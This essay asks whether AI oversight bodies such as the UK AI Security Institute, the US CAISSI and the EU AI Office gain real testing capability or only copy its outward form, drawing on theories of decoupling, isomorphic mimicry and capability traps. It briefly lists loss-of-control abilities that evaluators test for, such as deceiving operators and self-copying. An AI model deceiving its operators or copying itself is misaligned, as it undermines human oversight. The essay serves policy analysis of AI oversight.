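# Will AI oversight bodies gain real capability or only imitate it?

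## What are AI oversight bodies, and what would count as real capability?

An AI oversight body is a public organization that tests, monitors or regulates AI models or the companies that develop them. In autumn 2023, the United Kingdom announced the first state organization devoted to the safety of advanced AI, and the United States, the European Union, Japan and others have since set up their own. The EU's body can punish a developer that breaks the rules, but most of the others can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation.

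They are mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, though nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union, defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the models that qualify change as new ones are released. The declaration singles out these models because nobody fully understands what they can do, and it names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

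The worry about cybersecurity was justified. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could independently find thousands of vulnerabilities across the major operating systems. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that this led the White House, which had fought AI regulation from the start, to consider government review of models before release.

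An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A tester interested in hacking might give the model some tools, a practice network with known weaknesses and a time limit, and then score how far it gets. To test safeguards, the same person might try to talk the model into helping with something that its developer trained it to refuse. When British officials planned their institute, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they listed four areas to test:

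- skills that would help an attacker, for instance in cybercrime or biology
- harms to society, such as manipulation and bias
- the strength of a system's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or self-copying

The same officials conceded that evaluations might not show everything a model can do. A model that fails a task under one set of instructions may pass it with better tools or more attempts. An evaluation can therefore show that a model is able to do a task, but when the model fails, it may only mean that the tester could not get it to succeed.

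### Why governments wanted their own testers

Before the autumn of 2023, companies tested their own models and briefed officials on the risks (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*). A week before the Bletchley Park summit, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, objected that this left developers "marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He argued that they were racing one another to build the best model and did not always know what their models could become capable of. He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. In their plan for Britain's AI safety institute, his officials explained that this was because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. They also pointed out that no outsider could verify the results of the companies' own tests.

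Sunak proposed to build expertise inside the state before passing a law, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible rules for a technology that governments did not understand. He had already put £100 million into a Frontier AI Taskforce, and the new institute took over its research and testing (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

The summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023. The declaration committed its signatories, among other things, to developing "relevant public sector capability". On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states would help test the next generation of models before release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, presented the new British and American institutes as the means of doing this. The companies' commitment was voluntary, and according to the UK government's *Chair’s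 Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), several participants already thought that such commitments would need a legal basis in due course.

Singapore, Japan and Canada soon had institutes too, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their existing or planned institutes in an international network. The two original institutes later changed their names. The UK's became the AI Security Institute. The US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

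### Three kinds of body

The UK's AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, is the model for institutes that test without legal powers. Its founders wrote that it was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for release decisions. It studies models, researches ways to reduce their risks and tells governments and developers what it finds. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers. It also reported a criticism that their closeness to industry had been productive but might compromise their impartiality.

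The American center also lacks regulatory powers, but it has a different background, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that specializes in measurement and technical standards. From the start, its task was both to develop standard ways of testing AI and to run tests. By mid-2026, according to CSIS, it had voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their unreleased models. It had no statute of its own either. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a House committee was still advancing a bill to put the center into law.

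An Associated Press story carried by ABC News compares CAISSI to the federal road safety agency. That agency's staff crash-test cars, publish the results and set national safety standards. CAISSI's staff can test a model before its release only if the developer gives them access. Other parts of the federal government do have ways to stop a model. In June 2026, the government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos and a second Anthropic model.

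The EU AI Office is a regulator that enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its AI safety unit does work similar to that of the institutes. The office can request information from developers and impose sanctions. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, it has legal guarantees of comprehensive access to models that other jurisdictions often lack. If a company refuses a request, the British institute has to accept the refusal and the American center can at most complain to another part of government, but the AI Office can start a process that may lead to a fine.

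Legal powers are not enough to rank the three bodies, even though the EU's are the strongest, because a right to inspect is of little use to an inspector who does not know what to look for. Expertise and law can be developed in either order, and both orders can go wrong. Sunak wanted understanding to come first, while the EU wrote the law and then had to find people able to apply it to models that kept changing.

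### Authority, resources, access and capability

The claim that a government "has the means" to oversee AI can mean four different things. Authority is what the law permits an organization to demand, forbid or punish. Resources are its money, staff and computing power. Access is what a developer lets an evaluator see and use, such as early versions of a model, versions without safeguards, or internal records. Capability is what the organization can reliably do, including under pressure and against the wishes of those it oversees.

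Politicians easily confuse an oversight body's resources with its capability. In his speech before the summit, Sunak went straight from £100 million and some distinguished recruits to concluding that the UK was "doing far more than other countries to keep you safe". Money and recruits limit how much a body can attempt, but they do not establish what its staff can find out. The limits vary a good deal, with CAISSI's $10 million a year about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

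In the autumn of 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The institute regained access after 17 days, once Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Its staff were as skilled as before during those 17 days, but they had no legal means of getting the models. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) trace this weakness to the institute's dependence on the developers' goodwill.

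Testers can also have different levels of access to a model. With the most limited access, they can only send it questions and read its answers, much as a customer would. With deeper access, they can examine its internal workings, or the version that existed before the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Testers who see only the finished product may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or has it but refuses to use it.

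Suppose a country creates a Model Inspectorate that has everything except capability. Parliament gives it the right to see every frontier model 30 days before release and to fine any developer that holds something back. It has 150 staff and a generous budget. The developers comply, and with each model they supply a version without safeguards and 40,000 pages of internal test records.

Suppose the Inspectorate receives a new model that can break into a company's network if it has the right tools and three days to run. The inspectors give it the same 600 standard written questions they used last year, and it does about as well on hacking as its predecessor. They never give it the tools or the three days, because nobody on the staff has built a test that does. The developer's engineers noticed something odd during training and logged it on page 31,000 of the records, but the inspector who reads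 the log files it without recognizing what it describes. The Inspectorate publishes its report on time, with no serious concerns, and the model goes on sale.

The Inspectorate lacked someone who knew which test to build. Nobody broke a rule or withheld a document, so a larger fine would have changed nothing, and 50 more inspectors of the same kind would probably have asked the same 600 questions. A visitor would have had trouble noticing the problem, since the statute was in order and the reports were punctual. Scholars of state capability call the general pattern isomorphic mimicry, in which an organization adopts the outward form of successful organizations but not their function.

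### A question about function

An oversight body's capability, then, depends on whether it could find a serious danger that a developer had missed or hidden, and whether anything would change if it did.

To find dangers that a developer missed, an oversight body needs some skill or knowledge that the developer lacks. Governments, for example, hold secrets about weapons that no AI company should have. To find dangers that a developer hid, the body must choose for itself what to examine, and it needs records that it can check against one another.

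Voluntary access is weakest for detecting concealment, because the company decides what the tester sees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. This is good evidence that the institute can catch what developers miss, but much weaker evidence that it can detect concealment, since the developers had let it in.

There may be some dangers that no tester can detect for now. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the British institute itself believes current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A body can be capable and still be unable to answer a question, as long as it knows this and says so. The Inspectorate's fault was worse than ignorance because it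 reported "no serious concerns" based on a test that could not have revealed any.

It is fairer to ask whether anyone in the government could act on a testing institute's findings than whether the institute itself could, because the organization that finds a problem need not be the one that enforces a response. The UK created its institute to "minimise surprise" and deliberately gave it no power over release decisions. A dangerous model could therefore go on sale even if the institute did its job perfectly.

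As of October 2026, British ministers relied largely on persuasion. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The same month, the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Unless something like that clause becomes law, the institute cannot stop a developer that disputes its findings from releasing the model.

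## How can an organization look capable without becoming capable?

A public agency lasts only as long as someone keeps supporting it. Its supporters can see whether it has a statute, a well-known director and a published method, but often not how well it does its work. Research on schools, factories and the governments of poor countries explains how these visible features can keep an agency going for decades, often without anyone in it acting dishonestly.

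### Formal structure and daily work

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan distinguished an organization's formal structure (its chart of offices, programs and stated goals) from what its staff do all day. They proposed that organizations adopt certain structures partly because people in modern societies take them to be the rational way to pursue a purpose, whether or not anyone has checked that they work. Most theorists had assumed that formal structures exist to coordinate complicated work, but researchers kept finding rules that staff ignored and decisions that nobody carried out. A large firm, for example, sets up a safety department partly because a firm without one looks negligent. An econometric analysis attached to the firm's plans reassures investors even if no one has read it.

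Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs "myths". The beliefs may well be true, but people hold them without checking results. An organization that conforms to them gains money, commitment and protection from awkward questions, while one that invents its own structure has to show that the structure works.

Conforming to general rules can hurt an organization's work, because the rules fit particular cases badly. A government-prescribed curriculum, for example, may be wrong for a school's pupils. The school could defy the rule, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't suit the work, or promise a reform, but each of these would risk losing support. It is easier to decouple, which means keeping a lasting gap between the organization's formal rules and what it does day to day.

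Decoupling consists of ordinary habits. Managers hand work to professionals and don't look at it closely. They describe goals as activities, so a hospital's goal becomes treating patients, and they play down figures on how many it cures. Inspections still take place, but in a form unlikely to reveal problems. Outsiders accept this because a thorough inspection would imply that they doubted the staff's competence or good faith. Meyer and Rowan noticed that the American federal government usually evaluated welfare and education programs it only partly controlled, rather than its own.

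They also insisted that the confidence on display is "in no way fraudulent" and may even be the best way to get people to work hard under rules that don't fit the work. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations do more harm than good.

An organization's formal structure can drift further from its actual work when outsiders have trouble judging what it produces. A customer can inspect a car before buying it, but it is harder to judge how well a school has educated someone. Meyer and Rowan put government bureaucracies in the same class as schools. A body that tests AI models probably has even more room to drift, because years may pass before anyone learns that a reassuring report was wrong. Meyer and Rowan's article offers propositions and illustrations but no data of its own, so it explains how a gap between form and work could last, but not how often one does.

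### Three pressures toward the same form

In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Woody Powell, then at Yale, asked why organizations in the same line of work become so alike. They described three pressures:

- **Coercive pressure** comes from organizations that an organization depends on, and from the expectations of the society around it, according to a definition of theirs that the research network CPCRN quotes. A government that founds an institute because its allies expect one is giving in to it.
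- **Mimetic pressure** arises when nobody can say what success would look like. Copying an admired organization is then the safest choice, and an easy one to defend later.
- **Normative pressure** comes from the professions. People with the same training bring the same idea of a proper organization to every employer.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) sets limits on the theory. Where competition is fierce, organizations grow alike because the unfit ones fail, so the three pressures aren't needed to explain the similarity. The pressures matter where competition is weak and the organizations belong to a well-structured field. Public testers of AI seem to meet both conditions, since no rival can put them out of business and many have joined an international network.

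Powell also listed the objections he would raise if he were reviewing the original article today. One is that he and DiMaggio never explained what happens when the pressures conflict. They could conflict at a testing institute that hires both intelligence officers and academic computer scientists, because the two professions have different views on what to publish.

Two agencies may be alike because both copied something that works, so similarity is not a fault in itself. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a later review of this research, Boxenbaum observes that scholars have paid little attention to how organizations' growing similarity relates to decoupling. If ten institutes have the same organization chart, that is evidence of pressure to conform, but it doesn't establish that any of them lacks capability.

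### Isomorphic mimicry

In *Looking Like a State*, the development researchers Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) made the stronger claim that imitation can keep an organization from ever learning to do its job. They wanted to explain why decades of reform by governments and aid agencies had achieved so little, and they blamed this partly on isomorphic mimicry, or form without function, as in the imaginary Model Inspectorate.

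"Isomorphic" means having the same shape. The term originated in evolutionary biology and reached development studies through the sociology of organizations, according to Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*. The catalogue summary of Pritchett and de Weijer (2012), in *Fragile States*, explains that some animals survive by looking more dangerous than they are. A hoverfly has a wasp's stripes but no sting. The stripes protect it only as long as birds don't try a bite, and an agency that relies on looking capable is similarly safe only until someone tests it.

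In the Solomon Islands, for example, an international mission went in to restore security and justice after violence in the early 2000s. Its showpieces were a modern courthouse and jail, each costing millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. The jail held a handful of inmates, magistrates seldom visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

Pritchett and colleagues explain such results by asking where an organization gets its legitimacy. It can point to what it has accomplished, or it can point out that it does things the way a respected organization does them elsewhere. If the second is enough, everyone involved has a reason to settle for it:

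- **Funders** have to account for their money at the end of each year. They can count training sessions, equipment and new laws by then, and all of these look good in a report, even if the service itself hasn't improved.
- **Leaders** can defend a structure that experts have declared best practice. If they try something of their own and it fails, they have no such cover.
- **Front-line staff** are safest following the rules, and they keep to them more closely as conditions get worse. An official who adapts the rules to the case at hand takes a risk that nobody will reward.

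The authors think these incentives matter more than anyone's talent or character. A gifted inspector may behave much like a mediocre one if both get credit only for completed forms.

Good new ideas struggle to succeed under such conditions, because someone has to want, recognize and reward them. Pritchett and colleagues give the example of the personal computer, which they argue could never have emerged if engineers had been the ones choosing. In the 1980s it was plainly inferior to a mainframe, and engineers at the best firms dismissed it as a toy. It succeeded because buyers could choose it anyway.

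A public agency usually has no such buyers, and often it can't have competitors either, since people don't want rival police forces, for example. So an official with an unfamiliar method has to persuade the people who use the accepted one. Without an overall measure of results, the official can't show them that the method works, even if it does.

Pritchett and colleagues accept some copying. For example, a country that needs a vaccine should use one that already works. They object to copying in work that depends on judgment and on many dealings between people, such as teaching or deciding court cases. AI testing involves some of both kinds of work. An institute can quickly copy another's test questions, but that won't teach its staff which questions to ask about the next model.

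### Premature load bearing

An organization that looks mature is likely to get a mature organization's workload. Premature load bearing means giving a young organization tasks beyond its ability, so that it fails or pretends to succeed and does not learn. Pritchett and colleagues see this as a natural companion to mimicry. When an organization copies the form of a capable one, everyone believes it is ready, and the workload then uses up the time and goodwill it needed to become ready.

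Mozambique's new system for managing public money is a mild case. It has impressive laws and advanced software, and it compares well with those of other African countries. But ministry officials complained that it required management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

When an overloaded organization fails, the obvious remedies tend to leave it overloaded. A government may adopt a better policy, but if the new policy is just as hard to carry out, it too will fail a few years later. Training can help staff who lack skills, but it may not help enough for them to handle the work. Donors sometimes protect their own project by running it through a separate unit, which can succeed for years while the rest of the ministry does not improve.

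The remaining way to look capable without becoming capable is to spend more. In 1996, researchers surveying rural schools in several Indian states found a teacher absence rate of 48 percent. The government responded with a national program of bigger budgets, better buildings, more teachers and more training. Enrollment rose and many buildings improved, but when the researchers went back in 2008, their preliminary figure for teacher absence was again 48 percent.

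Limiting the task to what the staff can manage would often work better, but proposing it brings little professional reward. A minister who announces a smaller program looks unambitious, and a consultant who recommends one gets little credit for modern thinking.

### How long weak states would need to catch up

Pritchett and colleagues estimated how slowly weak states improve. They rescaled three indices of government performance for 2008 so that Somalia was at the bottom of each and Singapore at the top. They assumed that every country had started from the bottom at independence, which gives its highest possible average rate of improvement since then. They then calculated how long a country would take to reach Singapore's level at that rate.

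Myanmar scored 2.5 on one index that runs from 1 to 10, a gain of 1.5 points in the 60 years since 1948. At that rate, 0.025 points a year, it would need another 300 years to reach 10. Averaged over the three indices, the 15 weakest countries would need 672 years and the next group 209, while Haiti would need 1,768.

These figures are less exact than they look. If *x* is a country's score and *T* the number of years since independence, the calculation amounts to

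years needed = *T* × (10 − *x*) / (*x* − 1)

For a country near the bottom, *x* − 1 is close to zero, so a small error in the score greatly changes the answer. Had Myanmar scored 2 instead of 2.5, its estimated wait would have been 480 years. The formula also makes countries that became independent earlier look slower. Haiti has been independent since 1804, so with the same score as Myanmar, its progress would appear more than three times as slow. Estimates of Haiti's wait range from 583 to 4,080 years, depending on the index.

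The 672 years are best read as an illustration of how little these states have improved. A second calculation supports this. On ratings of bureaucratic quality and corruption that go back to 1985, the median country had not improved, and nearly all of the 30 weakest had got worse. But slow progress has many possible causes, including war and poverty, so these calculations can't show that mimicry was responsible. They also describe whole states, and a single agency may do much better or worse than the rest of its government.

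### When urgent work crowds out improvement

Pritchett and colleagues call this near-standstill a capability trap. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT had already used the phrase for a different problem, which can occur in an organization whose staff want to improve and know how. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), they asked why methods such as lean production had transformed a few companies and done little for most others that tried them. They concluded that the outcome depended on how the attempt to improve interacted with everything else going on in the workplace, and had little to do with the choice of method.

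Landry and Sterman's *The Capability Trap* describes how pressure for quick results can erode an organization's capability. When results fall short, managers can have people work harder, by adding hours, cutting corners and putting off maintenance, or they can invest in better skills, tools and methods. Harder work improves results immediately, while investment takes time to help. Because both need the same hours, pressure for quick results pushes investment out. Meanwhile skills go out of date, equipment wears out and experienced people leave. Results fall again, which makes harder work look even more necessary.

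Getting out of a capability trap is difficult because performance falls before it improves. Staff produce nothing while they are training or repairing tools. Repenning and Sterman's study of one company, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, found that this delay mattered a great deal, as did managers' beliefs about what caused the poor results. A manager who blames laziness will probably demand more effort from staff who actually lack time to improve.

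The theory grew out of work in manufacturing, and Landry and Sterman hypothesize that it also applies to public services. Their best illustration is the Washington Metro. A former general manager recalled that two-thirds of the people due at a safety training session wouldn't turn up, because their managers thought they were needed for something more important. In 2015, after a passenger died in a smoke-filled tunnel, a federal review found that staff had missed or fallen behind on scheduled maintenance and inspections.

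A small model makes the timing clearer. It is illustrative, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a testing agency has capability *K*, and its staff spend a share *s* of their time building capability, for instance by writing new tests. They spend the rest evaluating models. Each quarter the agency loses a fifth of its capability as tests go stale and people leave:

*K* next quarter = 0.8*K* + *s*

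output = (1 − *s*)*K*

If *s* stays at 0.4, capability settles at 2, because at that level the agency gains and loses 0.4 each quarter. Output is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Suppose a minister then asks for more evaluations, and the director cuts *s* to 0.1.

| Quarter after the cut | Capability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
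| Long run | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Output rises by half in the first quarter and doesn't fall below the old level until the fourth. Total output since the cut stays ahead of what the old schedule would have produced until the eighth quarter, so a director who leaves after 18 months has an excellent record.

The successor inherits the decline and may well make it worse. Cutting *s* to zero in the fifth quarter would give an output of 1.11 instead of 1.00, but output would then shrink by a fifth every quarter. If a later director instead finds output at its long-run low of 0.45 and puts *s* back to 0.4, output first falls to 0.30 and takes just over three years to get within 5 percent of the original 1.2. Few ministers would wait that long, particularly if nobody had told them that output would fall first.

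### What to expect of a new technical agency

If the three pressures are strong, new agencies in different countries should resemble the first one more than their own laws and industries would require. For example, a country with no frontier developer might still set up a team to test frontier models before release. An agency designed around a local problem would count against the theory.

Decoupling should be visible in what an agency reports. A decoupled agency would publish how many evaluations it had completed but little about what they had missed, and any outside review would check its procedures but not its findings. An agency that published its own misses and let outsiders rerun its tests would be hard to call decoupled. The companies it inspects may be decoupled too, with safety departments that their engineers can ignore without consequence.

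Isomorphic mimicry is easiest to recognize after a failure. Suppose a model has a dangerous skill that an oversight agency's tests didn't find. Staff who are judged on how well the agency does its job would rewrite the tests. In an agency whose support depends on looking capable, the tests would change only when a more admired agency changed its own, and the budget would hardly depend on what the staff had found.

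An AI oversight agency would face premature load bearing if its duties grew faster than its experienced staff. It would still meet its deadlines, but its work would be shallower, and after a failure it would get more training or another mandate. The risk would be lower if the agency could turn down tasks or postpone them until it had the people to do them.

In Repenning and Sterman's trap, the number of evaluations should rise at first, and the time spent on new tests should fall during a busy season of model releases and not recover afterwards. The later stages could look much like mimicry from outside, because in both cases the agency would be running old tests on new models. A few months without deadlines should help to distinguish the two. Staff who had only lacked time would use the months to build better tests, and output would dip before it rose. If the agency had relied on looking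 capable, its staff would more likely produce extra reports of the usual kind.

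## How common is imitation in government, and does it always fail?

Nobody has counted the public agencies that copy successful ones without doing the same work. Researchers have instead measured the gap between what a government's rules require and what its officials do. They have found large gaps in post offices, finance ministries and anti-corruption agencies, especially in poorer countries. Showing that imitation caused these gaps is much harder. Some agencies built on a borrowed model have worked.

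### Ten letters to each country

Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014), in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, made the cleanest measurement by using the post. They sent two letters to each of the five largest cities in 159 countries, addressed to nonexistent businesses on invented streets. Each envelope had a return address at a business school in New Hampshire and a request to return the letter if it couldn't be delivered. Inside was a single page in English, with nothing worth stealing. The researchers posted the last letters in February 2011 and tracked returns for a year.

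The design separates function from form because all the countries had the same formal duty, which therefore couldn't explain differences in their performance. All 159 had signed a postal convention that required them to return such letters within a month, at the expense of the sender's country. The task was simple, and no official could ask an absent sender for a bribe.

They performed very differently:

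| Countries | Letters returned | Returned within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 85% | 60% |
| Upper middle income | 67% | 43% |
| Lower middle income | 56% | 30% |
| Low income | 32% | 9% |
| All | 59% | 35% |

All ten letters came back from 21 countries, including Norway and Japan but also Uruguay and Algeria. None came back from 16 others, among them Russia, Egypt and Nigeria. The United Kingdom returned nine of its ten, but only two within 90 days, according to Chong and colleagues' country table.

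Ten letters are too few to rank individual countries. If a post office returned half of all such letters, a sample of ten could easily include from two to eight returns. The averages for each income group are more reliable, since each covers nearly 400 letters.

Chong and colleagues found that, even among countries of similar income, governments with less corruption and better-rated bureaucracies returned more letters. A poor country might score low because it sensibly put other work ahead of returning foreigners' mail, though they reply that the United States was paying for the return.

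Equipment and technology explained about 30 percent of the variation in the study's measure of returns per postal worker. The most useful technology was a postcode database that included street names, because it let sorting machines detect false addresses immediately. Countries that hired officials on merit also did better, while officials' relative pay had no clear effect. The study compared countries at a single point in time, so it can't prove that good management caused good service.

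The experiment shows that a government can accept a formal duty and then perform it always, sometimes or never. But the worst post offices may not have been imitating anyone, since a post office that was merely short of machines would have thrown away the same letters.

### Better laws than practice

Managing a national budget takes more judgment and many more people than returning a letter, and donors have spent decades helping African governments do it better. In *How Far Have Public Financial Management Reforms Come in Africa?* (2010), Matt Andrews of Harvard, who helped develop the theory of isomorphic mimicry, compared assessments of 31 of these governments. The assessors had graded each government from D to A on more than 70 aspects of how it planned, spent and accounted for public money, and Andrews converted the grades to a scale of 1 to 4.

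Three people independently sorted 64 of these aspects into law or procedure and practice. An aspect counted as law or procedure if a government could earn a C with little follow-through, for instance by having a budget calendar that it often missed. It counted as practice if a C required real activity, such as producing spending forecasts every year. The governments averaged 2.33 on law and procedure and 1.91 on practice. On a typical aspect of practice, 13 or 14 of the 31 governments got a D, compared with six or seven on a typical aspect of law or procedure.

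Pritchett and colleagues report that Mozambique averaged a B for its laws and a C for carrying them out. According to Public Finance Focus' *Out of Africa* (2013), about 90 percent of African countries scored lower on implementing laws than on passing them, though Ethiopia, the Seychelles and The Gambia did not.

Part of this gap follows from how Andrews sorted the aspects. A C is easier to get when a law alone can earn it. The averages therefore confirm that governments take the easier step more often, but sincere reformers halfway through their work would do the same. The averages also don't show that laws improved faster than practice, because Andrews had only one set of grades for each country.

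A low grade can also be harmless. Norway got Cs and Ds on some aspects of the same assessment, including internal audit, and its officials defended the practices behind those grades as suited to the way Norway works. The grades measure how closely a government follows international good practice, and a government may function well without following it.

Uganda is the best-documented case of the opposite problem. Andrews and Bategeka (2013), in *Overcoming the limits of institutional reform in Uganda*, collected scores from several organizations that had assessed both its rules and their use:

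| Area | Score for law and formal process | Score for practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting corruption | 98% | 51% |
| Government purchasing | 98% | 67% |
| Public finance | 70% | 50% |

Uganda's 98 percent score for anti-corruption law was the highest in the world, eight points above the United States. Its purchasing law was also almost flawless, but only 1 percent of contracts finished within budget and 29 percent on time. Uganda had also put all its hospital directors and 92 percent of its head teachers on performance contracts, but nobody had assessed progress on 56 percent of the targets in the national development plan.

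The anti-corruption scores came from Global Integrity, an organization that in 2007 began publishing the gap between countries' laws and their enforcement. Its researcher Norah Mallaney wrote that Uganda's gap was the largest it had seen. In 2009, Global Integrity judged Ghana's anti-corruption law flawless too, but its enforcement much stronger than Uganda's. As with the letters, countries with equally good rules on paper behaved differently.

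Global Integrity suspected that Uganda had written its laws to satisfy foreign donors. This is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it, because a government that sincerely wanted to fight corruption and lost to powerful people who profited from it would get the same scores.

### Regulators that are independent only on paper

Richer countries have these gaps too. Many European governments have made their regulators independent of ministers, with legal protections such as long terms of office and a separate budget. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, argue that governments did this partly because others had. A government was more likely to create an independent regulator when more of them already existed, even after controlling for many other factors. In some industries, the burden of justification eventually shifted from governments that set one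 up to those that didn't.

One study compared 16 European regulators to find out whether legal independence made them independent in practice. It judged independence in practice by signs such as how often people moved between the regulator and politics, and how much influence politicians had over the regulator's budget. The Swedish finance regulator and the Dutch telecom regulator had strong legal protections but little independence in practice. The German finance regulator and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than in law. Legal independence was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

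Across all 16 cases, each additional point of legal independence went with 0.37 more points of real independence. The standard error was 0.43, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.55 to 1.29, and the estimate isn't statistically different from zero. Sixteen cases are too few to tell whether the law had no effect or made regulators exactly as independent as it said they should be.

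The law appears to matter when more cases are studied. Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2012) found that legal independence was an important cause of real independence among regulators in seven fields in 17 West European countries. Respect for the rule of law also mattered, as did the number of political actors who had to agree before anyone could punish a regulator. Hanretty and Koop used a simpler measure of real independence, based on how often an agency's head changed and whether this happened soon after a change of government. This measure let them include more agencies, but it can miss quiet obedience, because an agency's head can keep the job by doing what ministers want.

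Even an agency with real independence may lack capability, because it may not understand the industry. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports a study in which the legal independence of national competition authorities had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. It also notes that actual independence might matter where legal independence doesn't. Investment and inflation depend on much else, so they are an indirect measure of how well a competition authority works.

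### Did copying cause the weakness?

None of these researchers compared agencies that copied their structure with similar agencies that designed their own. Without that comparison, at least three other explanations fit the evidence about as well as mimicry.

Practice may lag because it involves more people. Andrews compared governments' scores on two similar accounting tasks. They averaged 2.55 on checking the treasury's own records against its bank accounts, which a single office could do, and 1.71 on clearing advances and temporary accounts, many of them held by other ministries. A country's urge to look modern should affect both tasks. Andrews's later paper, *Why distributed end users often limit public financial management reform success* (2014), used a survey of government accountants in Eastern and Southern Africa to test why staff outside the central offices often don't use laws and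 systems.

Governments may also lack the skills to use what they adopt. CABRI's *Assessing public financial management capabilities in Africa* (2021) describes an emerging consensus that this lack of skills is the main reason for limited progress, even where ministers are committed and money is available. Scholars of mimicry would answer that copying keeps governments from developing those skills. Testing that would require following the same agencies for years.

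The third possibility is that weakness causes copying. A ministry with nobody able to draft a budget law will probably copy one, and its budgets will probably be poor either way. The copied law and the poor budgets would then appear together even if the law did no harm.

Andrews derived a more specific prediction from the theory. If governments reform to gain legitimacy, change should be easiest in parts of an organization that are visible to outsiders, peripheral to its work and run by a small group of professionals. In *Isomorphism and the Limits to African Public Financial Management Reform* (2009), he reported that some parts of the 31 budget systems appeared more limited to this kind of change than others. This is weak evidence for mimicry, since peripheral work that involves few people is also easier for honest reformers to change.

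The theory of mimicry is hard to test because people tend to use the word only after a copied agency fails. When one succeeds, they tend to say that the government learned from others. If researchers pick their cases that way, imitation will always seem to fail. The verdict can also depend on the date. An observer could have
 cited the Uganda Revenue Authority in 1998 as proof that borrowed models work, and in 2010 as a case of form without function. Uganda created it in the early 1990s as a semi-autonomous tax agency, a model that later spread across Africa. By 1998, according to Andrews and Bategeka, revenue had risen from about 7 percent of national income to about 11 percent, one of the largest increases in the world at the time. Revenue then stalled and stayed below 14 percent until a one-off gain from oil in 2011/12, against an African average of 20 percent. The authority still had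 a perfect score for formal autonomy.

### When form comes first

The Revenue Authority's early years are evidence that an imported structure can work. Copying is most likely to help when the task is much the same everywhere, as Pritchett and colleagues accept for vaccines. The postcode database is probably another example, because a post office that buys one doesn't need to work out for itself how to sort mail, and the machine will reject a false street name in any country.

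Where a task does depend on local conditions, an empty form may still be a useful start. A law that officials ignore gives other people something to hold them to. According to Andrews, after Benin began requiring competitive bidding on government contracts, a local group called Fonac started monitoring whether officials complied. The requirement gave Fonac an agreed standard to check the contracts against.

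Some evidence suggests that institutions develop real capability after adopting its outward form. Andrews sorted the 31 governments into five leagues by performance. Governments in the middle league were strengthening their laws and budget planning but were still weak in practice, while those in the top league had the laws and seemed to be improving their practice too. Similarly, Gilardi and Maggetti report that older regulators tend to have more real independence from politicians.

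But both findings compare different organizations at one time rather than following the same ones as they mature. Countries in the top league tended to have growing economies and stable politics, so they may never have resembled those in the middle. Old regulators may be more independent partly because governments abolished or merged the weak ones. Andrews also doubts that waiting is enough. He lists reasons officials don't carry out laws, including poor coordination, bad incentives and a lack of political will, and points out that time helps only if people use it well.

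### An early stage or a permanent substitute

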